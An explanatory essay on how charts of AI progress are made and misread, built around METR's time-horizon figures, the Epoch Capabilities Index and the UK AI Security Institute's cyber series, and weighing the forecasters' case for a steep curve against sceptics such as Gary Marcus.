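# Selective benchmark charts in the public argument over AI progress

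## How a chart of AI progress is made

Progress charts plot AI test results against release date, cost or computing power, and people use them as evidence of how fast AI is improving. The results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a scoring rule, that developers and outside testers use to compare AI models. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI researchers and Wall Street investors pore over one such chart for signs that the boom is accelerating or tapering off, or for confirmation of what they already believed.

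That chart comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR (2026) published the five figures below, among others, in January 2026. Each is a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. OpenAI made GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5, and Anthropic made the two Claude models.

| Model | Release date | 50% time horizon (minutes) | 95% confidence interval |
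|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

On an ordinary axis running from 0 to 320 minutes, GPT-4 sits about one per cent of the way up. The plotted values rise by less than an hour over the first 23 months and by more than four hours over the next nine, so the chart looks like it shows a surge that began in 2025.

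Plotting the same five METR figures on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances mean equal multiples, turns the surge into a steady climb in which 2025 doesn't stand out. A straight line from the first point to the last corresponds to a horizon that doubles about every 151 days. The line passes through 92 minutes at the date of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 116 at o3 and 194 at GPT-5, all within METR's confidence intervals.

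### Measuring a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and METR applied it to a larger set of tasks for its 2026 figures. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which very slow attempts distort less than they would an ordinary average. Where METR lacks usable timings, it relies on estimates. The original tasks ranged in length from one second to 30 hours. They included picking the shell script out of four file names (three seconds), writing a data-conversion script (56 minutes) and speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies on past data (eight hours).

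Then the model attempts the same tasks, several times each, and METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure. Success gets rarer as tasks get longer. For each model METR fits a logistic curve to this pattern, a smooth line that slopes from near-certain success on the shortest tasks to near-certain failure on the longest:

p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The fitting procedure finds the β and h that best match the model's record. When t equals h, the inner bracket is zero and the probability of success is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

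The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, a model with a 50% horizon of five hours completes 80% of tasks that take people one hour. Its success rate also falls gradually beyond five hours, and it still completes a little over a third of ten-hour tasks.

METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a time horizon measures task difficulty, and that models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes therefore does not mean that it can work unattended for that long. Nor does it mean an even chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed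 every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed also started each task without prior context, as a new contractor would, and the tasks are mostly software work, which critics consider a poor guide to ordinary jobs.

The confidence intervals deserve as much attention as the estimates. METR computes them by repeatedly resampling its tasks and runs at random and refitting the curve, which shows how much the estimate depends on the particular tasks in the set. In a note for METR, one of the method's main authors said they had no idea whether the true time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

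### From the numbers to the picture

The first step in making a progress chart is choosing a benchmark. Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks a model gets right, which cannot exceed 100. Once the best models score close to 100, the benchmark is saturated. It no longer separates them, and a curve of its scores flattens however fast the models are improving. A time horizon has no fixed maximum, which is much of its appeal, but the supply of hard tasks can still run out. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out that METR can measure a model's ability precisely only with a mix of tasks the model passes and tasks it fails. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and the interval for its time horizon ran from 5 hours to 66. In a progress report that month, METR (2026) called the task set nearly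 saturated, and it later added a warning to its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Revising a benchmark can also change the chart. For its January release, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, added long ones, and repaired or removed some that were confusing or had faulty scoring. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. The ratio between them went from about 26 to about 61, though neither model had changed. METR considers the new set an improvement, and most new estimates fall within the old intervals, so the revision is reasonable despite its large effect on this comparison. The January table is no longer METR's latest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated it in November 2026, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's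 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A chart-maker who distrusts any single benchmark can use a composite index, which gives each model one score computed from many benchmarks. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) observe in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the resulting unit is harder to interpret than hours of human work. An index can also hide differences in how models rank on its component benchmarks. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite from the research group Epoch AI. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164.

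Scores also depend on test conditions. Each model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and sets the number of attempts. METR ran five models on its original tasks under two harnesses, its own Vivaria and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. The horizon of o3 was 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 122 and 164. Sonnet's horizon was therefore 30 per cent longer than o3's under Vivaria and more than twice as long under Inspect. Much of that difference is probably noise, since o3's two results were nearly equal on the enlarged task set (116 and 119 minutes), but it can change which of two closely matched models scores higher. Settings can also differ within a single comparison. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that when OpenAI compared its GPT-6.2 Astra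 with Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, the two ran at differently named reasoning settings, and the scores covered 122 tasks for one and 113 for the other.

Chart makers also have to choose which models to plot. A chart of every release mixes small, cheap models with the best ones, so many charts show only the frontier, the models that held the best score when they came out. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because some of the others were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. The five-row table above is narrower still. It omits a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, for which METR estimates a horizon of 3.6 minutes, and GPT-4o, from May 2024, at about 5 minutes. The straight line through the table predicts 10 and 25 minutes at those dates, well above METR's intervals for both models. With these two models included, the steady climb becomes a long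 flat stretch followed by a steep rise.

The window is the span of dates that a chart or fitted line covers, and it sets the baseline against which the newest results look fast or slow. A doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double if it grows exponentially. METR's doubling time is 131 days with a window that starts in 2023 and 89 days with one that starts in 2024.

The two opening drawings differ in their choice of scale. An ordinary axis emphasises the minutes gained, while a logarithmic axis emphasises the rate of growth, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both tenfold increases cover the same distance on a logarithmic chart.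 Most of the rise from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls in the easier range between 2 and 30 minutes.

Many chart-makers also draw a fitted curve through the points, and its shape implies a forecast. An exponential keeps multiplying, while an S-curve speeds up and then, past its inflection point, slows towards a ceiling. METR fits an exponential because it matched the data to March 2025 far better than a straight-line or hyperbolic trend did. It rejects the S-curve because it has seen no slowing, and because the early half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would move the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from these points, but a weaker reason to believe that there isn't one. Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates play no part in METR's horizon estimates, so the rise does not come from the way METR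 computes them.

The last step is writing the caption, which turns a measurement into a claim. The last row of the table supports the caption "Claude Opus 4.5 completes about half of the software tasks that take people five hours", but not "AI can now do five hours of work on its own". Changing the chart's points or axes would not make the second caption accurate.

### Error, selection and cherry-picking

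Some charts mislead because they contain errors. An error here is a fault that the chart's maker would correct on discovering it, whichever direction it skewed the results. In March 2026, for example, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that had affected its measurements, including the January figures.

Every chart involves selection, because nobody can plot everything. Selection is any choice of what a chart shows and omits, and the term implies neither carelessness nor deceit. A selection is defensible if its maker can give a reason for it that does not depend on the result. For example, METR left some older models out of the January release because the public could no longer use them, a reason that would hold whether their scores were high or low. Cherry-picking is selection that favours a conclusion that would not hold under a fair alternative selection.

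Anyone can test a chart without knowing its maker's motives by checking whether an equally reasonable choice would reverse its message. For example, a chart of only the last four rows of the table could be captioned "Gains are shrinking with every release". The arithmetic would be correct, since the horizon of o3 is 2.0 times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5's is 1.8 times that of o3, and Claude Opus 4.5's is 1.5 times that of GPT-5. But the message fails because the intervals of neighbouring models overlap heavily, and a window that opens with GPT-4 shows faster growth after February 2025 than before it.

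The two opening drawings also do poorly on the test. The "steady climb" disappears when GPT-4o is added back. The "surge that began in 2025" disappears on a logarithmic scale, because the horizon grew about twelvefold in the roughly nine months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about fivefold in the nine months after. The data still support the plainer statement that the best measured horizon rose from a few minutes to several hours in under three years.

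An alternative is "equally reasonable" only if it answers the same question as the original. Fable's lead in software engineering refutes a claim that Astra is ahead across the board, but not a claim that Astra has the highest composite score.

The same data can also support one claim better than another. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's human timings to allow for failed attempts and for tasks that no human had completed. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the timings could shift a single model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. On this evidence, a claim about the pace of growth is much safer than a claim that one model's horizon is five hours and another's is four. The post has not been formally reviewed, and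 its author could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might change the doubling time. METR (2026) reached a compatible view of its own analysis in a March research note. It found that most reasonable changes to the modelling kept the results within the published intervals, and that the largest uncertainty came from which tasks the set includes.

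## The forecasters' and campaigners' case for a steep curve

People who expect very powerful AI within a few years rely mostly on the claim about pace, which is the safer of the two. They point out that several organisations have built their own tests, that results on all of them have climbed steeply, and that extending such trends has predicted AI progress better than experts who expected progress to slow. They want governments and employers to act before the evidence is complete because, if capabilities double every few months, there will be little time between the first clear warning and the event itself.

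### From a trend to a date

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). His central chart plots "effective compute" by year on a logarithmic scale. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted upwards for more efficient algorithms. He estimated that hardware and algorithms each added about half an order of magnitude a year, for a combined tenfold annual increase. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He argued that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, by about 2027, would plausibly yield a system able to do an AI researcher's job. He wrote that believing this required only believing in "straight lines on a graph".

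However, the curve shows computing power, and only an analogy with school ages connects it to the forecast of ability. Nobody had measured GPT-2 against preschoolers on a common scale that extends to researchers, so the label at the top could be wrong even if every point on the chart is correct.

METR's time horizon offered a measured output to extend instead. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on it for their scenario *AI 2027*, and Julian Schrittwieser built a short essay on it, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025). Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on game-playing systems at DeepMind, complained that commentators took the mistakes AI makes today as permanent, much as people dismissed Covid in early 2020 while cases were doubling. Besides METR's chart he used results from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark on which professionals from 44 occupations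 compare AI-made work with work by people in their own field. He made three dated predictions:

- by mid-2026, models will be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day;
- before the end of 2026, at least one model will match human experts across many industries;
- by the end of 2027, models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks.

The first prediction was slightly bolder than the trend he was extending. METR's figure for GPT-5 at the time was 138 minutes, and doubling every seven months would have brought that to eight hours in late August 2026. METR's central estimate passed eight hours in February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May. So his prediction came true months early on the measure he used, which is based on a 50% success rate. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, as Kwa and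 colleagues found, Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours would fall to two or three. An employer who heard "work autonomously for a full day" probably expected something closer to the 80% standard.

The second prediction also looks good on its own benchmark. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that graders rated GPT-5.2's output as good as or better than the professionals' in about 71 per cent of GDPval comparisons. But OpenAI built the test and ran it on its own model, and the tasks are self-contained pieces of work, so "match the performance of experts" is a generous description of the result. The third prediction isn't due yet.

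MirrorCode, a newer benchmark, gives some idea of how far models had come by the summer. Clark (2026) describes it in *Import AI 466*. A model must rebuild a program that it can run from the command line, without access to the source code or the web. Claude Opus 4.7 completed one task in 14 hours for $251. METR and Epoch AI estimate that a person would need between 2 and 17 weeks. Leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 per cent on the benchmark and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, rightly finds the results striking, but they concern an unusually well-specified kind of job, since the model can check its work against the original program at every step. The estimate of human time is also imprecise, with an upper end more than eight times the lower.

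Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the most detailed version of the case in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. It reports that Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of 12 hours a year after that. Anthropic says progress is accelerating, with task length now doubling roughly every four months instead of every seven. If that rate holds, it expects tasks that take a skilled person days to come into range in 2026 and tasks that take weeks in 2027.

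Those three points don't show acceleration. The horizon grew about 22-fold from the first to the second and eightfold from the second to the third. The middle figure may partly explain this, since METR's January table gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 minutes, with 90 well inside the interval. With 60, the multiples are 15 and 12. The easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes may also contribute, because the first increase crosses it. Either way, the claim of acceleration rests on the comparison with the years before 2024.

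The forecast is better supported than the claim of acceleration. Even if the doubling time returned to seven months starting in February 2026, a time horizon of 12 hours would grow to about 35 hours by the end of 2026 and about 115 hours, or nearly three working weeks, by the end of 2027. A horizon starting at five hours, the bottom of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, would reach a little over one working week by the end of 2027. "Days this year, weeks next year" therefore follows from almost any version of METR's trend, provided that the trend continues and that "capable of" means succeeding half the time on tasks like METR's.

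Anthropic adds internal evidence that no outside benchmark could supply. One standard exercise asks a model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. On the most open-ended coding work, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also identified 129 points at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful path, and asked models to suggest a better next step. Its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

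From all this Anthropic concludes that every capability it can measure has followed the same curve. That is too strong, because the measures all moved in the same direction but not along the same curve. A success rate can't keep multiplying the way a speed-up can, and a rise from 51 to 64 per cent doesn't show whether the underlying ability grows exponentially. Claude models also judged the last two measures, and Anthropic warns that its 129 cases are not a like-for-like comparison, because it picked moments where the human had gone wrong.

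### Does extending the line beat expert judgement?

In early 2025, someone extending METR's seven-month doubling trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes would have predicted about three hours by 5 February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out. METR's estimate for that model is about four times as high, and its whole interval lies above the prediction. The extrapolation was too cautious, and a forecast that the trend would flatten would have missed by more.

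People who follow the field closely have also underestimated AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a researcher at METR guesses that AI agents will have a horizon of over 100 hours on METR-style software tasks by the end of 2026, which would need a doubling about every three and a half months from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) also puts the doubling time during 2025 at roughly three and a half months. Its author, who forecasts AI progress, revised their expectations after Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 far exceeded them, and Opus 4.6 then exceeded the revised ones. One surprise is weak evidence, as the post acknowledges, because some models will always be larger jumps than others, but repeated surprises in the same direction suggest that the forecaster's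 method is biased.

Whether trend lines deserve trust in general is harder to settle. In an exchange on the blog Astral Codex Ten that cites *Situational Awareness*, one participant calls the track record of such predictions "pretty shaky", and another points to Moore's law, American GDP and the spread of solar panels. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because Moore's law is famous for having lasted, and a list of famous trends leaves out those that broke early. A fair test would use trend lines, including ones about AI, that were chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out.

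In *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, Sourbut (2026) thinks METR's graph is persuasive because it combines a fairly meaningful vertical axis with a fairly predictable trend, which is rare in AI. He is frustrated that the obvious takeaway is only that "the line goes up", with no explanation of what keeps it going. Without a mechanism, a forecaster can't tell which conditions the trend depends on or when they will fail.

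Some forecasters who argue for a steep curve propose a mechanism that implies a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January figures, estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It ties the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. Companies at first devoted a small share of their computing budget to this, so they could raise that share very quickly. This source of growth runs down once the share is sizeable, and the author expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The author still thinks the current rate suggests a median of three years to human-level AI.

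### The British cyber series, and how independent it is

Tasks from another group can help test whether METR's trend is a product of METR's own tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses its own set of hacking tasks, which it also grades by how long they take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could handle was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models performed above both trends, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

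The first estimate implies growth of 2.8 times a year, and the second nearly six times. Such a large revision within three months shows how strongly the newest few models affect any such fit. METR's estimated doubling time fell similarly, from seven months to about four, over a similar period. A reader might take the two revisions as separate evidence of the same acceleration.

The two series are partly independent because the institute has its own staff and tasks. A faulty scoring script at METR, or a curve-fitting mistake such as the one METR corrected in March, would not affect the British figures. To that extent, the British figures rule out the possibility that the steep rise comes from one small organisation's errors.

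But both series test models from the same few companies. When one of those companies finds a better training method, both lines jump, so their agreement doesn't help predict whether another jump will come. The tasks also overlap, because METR's include cybersecurity. Both series also measure difficulty by how long a person would take to solve a self-contained problem whose solution can be checked. If models improve faster on checkable problems than on ordinary work, both series will overstate general progress, even if they agree with each other.

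Anthropic's figures are even less independent. Its headline doubling time uses METR's measurements, and its internal tests cover only its own models. METR also helped produce the human-time estimate for MirrorCode, and composite indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index cover many of the same models. Counting each of these as a separate confirmation would make the case look several times stronger than it is. Together, they provide very good evidence that performance is rising fast on well-specified technical tasks, especially in software.

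### How METR's chart reached the public argument

Comparisons did much to bring the chart to people who had never heard of METR. Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* opens his column *How do you measure an AI boom?* with Gordon Moore, who saw the density of components on a chip doubling roughly every year. Roose notes that Moore's law held for more than 50 years. His second, less comfortable comparison is with Mary Meeker, the stock analyst whose slides of explosive internet growth moved markets in the early 2000s. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, a forum post, records that METR itself had drawn the parallel with Moore's law, and Thompson, on his own site, writes of "the Moore's Law of AI".

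In *Building technology to drive AI governance* (2026), Jacob Steinhardt of the AI research group Transluce draws an analogy with climate science. He argues that people can't regulate what they can't measure, and points to the Keeling Curve, the long record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, as a foundation of modern climate policy. He suggests that METR's time horizons could guide AI policy in a similar way. They have doubled about every seven months since 2019, and if this continues, agents could do month-long tasks on their own within a few years. This is consistent with a seven-month doubling from Claude Opus 4.5, which would reach a month of work, counted as 167 hours, in about three years.

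Nguyen and Fithian point out that Moore and Keeling were plotting physical quantities, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate that others can criticise and improve. Steinhardt also concedes that carbon dioxide was a natural thing to track because scientists understood how emissions lead to warming, while the right quantity for AI is "less obvious". The Keeling comparison is a fair account of what a public measurement can do for policy, but it does not support the forecast, because AI lacks the causal link that made the carbon record so alarming.

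Campaigners took up the chart quickly. *Measuring is not enough anymore* reports that the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, used it to call for "proactive governance". The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian write that it helped to inspire calls for a slowdown well before the idea reached American front pages in the summer of 2026, and they name the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders among the advocates. They cite no speech or text by either man, so it is uncertain how much the chart influenced them, and the claim is weak evidence in Sanders's case. Bengio's connection is easier to document, because he chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls the chart a key reference for that report.

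An essay by Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, spread the steep curve more widely than any other text. In *Something Big Is Happening*, Shumer (2026) compares the current moment with February 2020, just before Covid changed everyone's life. He cites METR's measurements, which rose from ten minutes to nearly five hours and doubled every seven months. According to VibeCodeHQ's summary of the passage, the doubling time may be shortening to four months. Wikipedia's article on the essay puts its reported views at more than 80 million.

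Two days later *Fortune* ran Shumer's abridged version, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), which omitted METR's work, the one piece of evidence that a reader could have looked up. It kept the conclusions that AI improves "at everything simultaneously", that nothing people do on a computer is safe in the medium term, and that the debate over whether AI has hit a wall "is over". Shumer now supports them mainly with his own working week, in which he describes an app, leaves for four hours and returns to find it finished. That is useful testimony about software, the field METR's tasks also come from, but it tells a lawyer or an accountant much less. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply in the same magazine, accept that AI now completes complex, time-intensive tasks at record speed but reject nearly everything Shumer builds on it.

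The most commonly omitted caveat is the success rate. *The most important graph in AI right now*, a podcast with METR's chief executive, includes it, describing models as having "a 50% chance" of completing a task that takes an expert an hour. Steinhardt leaves the rate out. Roose and Anthropic both write that models complete such tasks "reliably", which overstates a 50% success rate. Roose also presents the measure as how long an agent can work before getting stuck, an interpretation METR rejects.

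Some accounts also dropped other limits. Roose says plainly that the tasks cover only programming and AI research. But a news report carried in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* in February 2026 said AI was becoming "twice as good" every seven months, when only the length of the tasks had doubled. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* had earlier warned that many people took METR's paper to predict that within five years AI would do any remote job a person could do in a month, though the paper tested only technical and reasoning tasks. Steinhardt and Anthropic both keep the condition "if the trend continues." Anthropic also describes a future in which its exponentials turn out to be S-curves, though it calls that unlikely.

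### Acting before the evidence is complete

Schrittwieser and Shumer both use Covid as an analogy because early exponential growth looks harmless. If horizons double every four months, a government that spends a year confirming the trend will then face horizons eight times as long. If they double every seven months, the horizons will be a little over three times as long. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its June post, draws the practical conclusion that the time for deliberation is short and promises meetings with policymakers, researchers and civil society.

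The analogy helps the case less than its users suppose. Epidemiologists knew that Covid cases multiplied because each infected person infected several more. They also knew that every wave would slow as people changed their behaviour or became immune. AI's trend has no such settled explanation, though campaigners propose recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build still better ones. Anthropic's internal figures matter more to this argument than another benchmark would because they bear on whether AI systems have started to do this on their own. Anthropic says they haven't, and that people still choose the research problems.

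Roose asked METR's researchers, who know the chart's weaknesses well, how likely it was that an "intelligence explosion" of this kind would begin in 2026. Their answers ranged from less than 1 per cent to around 10 per cent. Even without Shumer's certainty, those odds justify a good deal of preparation, just as a small chance of fire justifies an alarm.

The strength of the campaigners' case depends on what they ask for. Better measurement, which Steinhardt wants, requires little sacrifice and would be worth having even if the curve flattened next year. A slowdown requires far more. When Anthropic loosened its own safety rules, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that to stop training models alone while competitors press ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". A joint slowdown would answer his objection, but the case for it depends much more than the case for better measurement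 on how likely the steep curve is to continue.

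## The sceptics' case for a flattening curve

Sceptics doubt that the steep curve will continue, and some doubt that it matters much if it does. They argue that gains on tests don't necessarily carry over to real work, that each gain costs more than the last, and that the model causing the latest alarm usually fits an existing trend. Only the argument about cost implies that the curve will flatten. Scores could keep climbing without matching gains in real work, and a model that fits the trend is evidence that the trend hasn't flattened yet.

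### Gary Marcus's charts of 2024

In April 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opened *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* by objecting to a claim about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. The business professor Ethan Mollick had written that their capabilities were doubling every 5 to 14 months. The study he linked to had measured how much computing power a model needs to reach a given level of performance, and found that this halved about every eight months. Marcus was right to object, because needing less computing power to reach the same score doesn't mean that models are reaching higher scores.

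He also disliked a new OpenAI graph that compared two very recent models and left out earlier ones. So he charted the accuracy of GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. Accuracy rose sharply from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but only slightly from the GPT-4 of March 2023 to the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024.

Marcus himself pointed out the main weakness, MMLU's ceiling of 100 per cent. His "gut sense" was that models had not yet reached the real ceiling, but scores on a capped test start to flatten long before models reach it. Suppose a model's ability grows in equal steps, each multiplying the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. Starting from 50 per cent, its score rises to 73, 88, 95 and then 98. The gains shrink from 23 points to 3 even though ability grows at a constant rate.

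To get round this, he turned to Connections, the *New York Times* word puzzle, on which he thought bright people could score above 90 per cent and models were nowhere near that. He found a similar pattern, with a big improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 and a modest one from GPT-4 to two versions of GPT-4 Turbo. That answers the objection about the ceiling, but both charts compare models released at unequal intervals. OpenAI took almost three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the gain over 13 months would look small by comparison even if the pace of progress were constant.

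Later measurements nonetheless support Marcus's reading of those 13 months. The table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists GPT-4 at 125.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo at 127.3. METR's horizons also barely moved between March and November 2023. But progress then sped up, and Epoch dates the start of the acceleration to the month of Marcus's essay. OpenAI's o1 reached 142.3 on the index in December 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154.0 in November 2025. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the best score has risen from 18 per cent to 98.5 per cent, according to the dashboard site Globaia (2026).

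Marcus at first drew the opposite conclusion. In a later post, *CONFIRMED*, he declared his claim proved, citing the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's complaint that extra chips no longer brought matching improvements and a report that gains were slowing with OpenAI's next model, Orion. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch scores it at 137.2, five points below o1, which was already on sale.

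Marcus's argument holds up as a narrower claim about the limits of one method. Making LLMs bigger was bringing smaller gains, and OpenAI got further with reasoning models such as o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as other models. It is therefore risky to assume that a flat curve will stay flat, because developers have every reason to look for another method when the current one produces smaller and smaller gains.

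### One index, two trends

Two years later the argument had moved to METR's chart. When METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, some people on social media panicked. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026) that the chart covers only software tasks and requires only a 50 per cent success rate, and that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch index, a broader measure. He based the last point on a graph by the technology writer Ramez Naam.

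One of the best-known claims of acceleration comes from the same index. Epoch reports that the best score on the index grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. The table below compares Epoch's two fitted rates with the slopes of straight lines between pairs of models.

| Stretch of the Epoch index | Points a year |
|---|---|
| Epoch's fit before April 2024 | about 8 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo (March 2023 to April 2024) | 1.4 |
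| Epoch's fit after April 2024 | about 15 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (August 2025 to September 2026) | 15 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 (August 2025 to November 2026) | about 19 |

Progress has sped up if the window spans April 2024, but is on trend if the window starts later. Other estimates of the recent pace are close to Epoch's 15 points a year. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives an Epoch figure of 14 points a year since late 2024, and 16.4 since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index.

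Growth described as "on trend" is faster than the phrase suggests. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), cites Epoch's rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every four months, the figure that alarms campaigners. At 8 points, it doubles about every seven and a half months, close to METR's older estimate. Marcus's unremarkable straight line and the campaigners' frightening exponential therefore describe much the same growth, although the agreement is not an independent check, since anyone deriving such a rule would compare the two measures.

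His point is still a fair answer to the claim that Mythos had broken with the past, but it is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that returns were diminishing. If models in 2026 were on a trend that had begun in 2024, then returns had not diminished in the two years after he made that claim.

The evidence for acceleration also has weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* warns that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain, and the slower rate before the acceleration is partly based on them. Even GPT-4's interval runs from 114.6 to 132.7, which is wider than a year's progress at the current pace. A forum post, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, compares the index to IQ because modelling assumptions determine how much ability a point represents. A near-doubling in points gained per year therefore doesn't necessarily mean that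 ability grew almost twice as fast.

The speed-up may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch tested four measures and found acceleration in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It found none on WeirdML, a coding benchmark that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. This fits Marcus's view that recent gains owe much to code interpreters and automatic checking, which work best on formal problems. But WeirdML is a single exception, with only about a year of data from before reasoning models, and scores on it rose steadily.

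Since November, the "on trend" reading has been harder to defend. Globaia puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, eight points above GPT-6 Astra's score two months earlier. At 15 points a year, that gain should have taken about six months. One model can't establish a new trend, and Epoch refits the index as results come in, so the gap may shrink.

METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and found a faster pace of progress there. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes their main estimate that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate depends heavily on which models are included, and Globaia notes that it fell to 1.4 when METR added other companies' models. The blogger TheZvi, who finds the report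 alarming, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise an unchanged rate, though including unreleased models rules out that reading.

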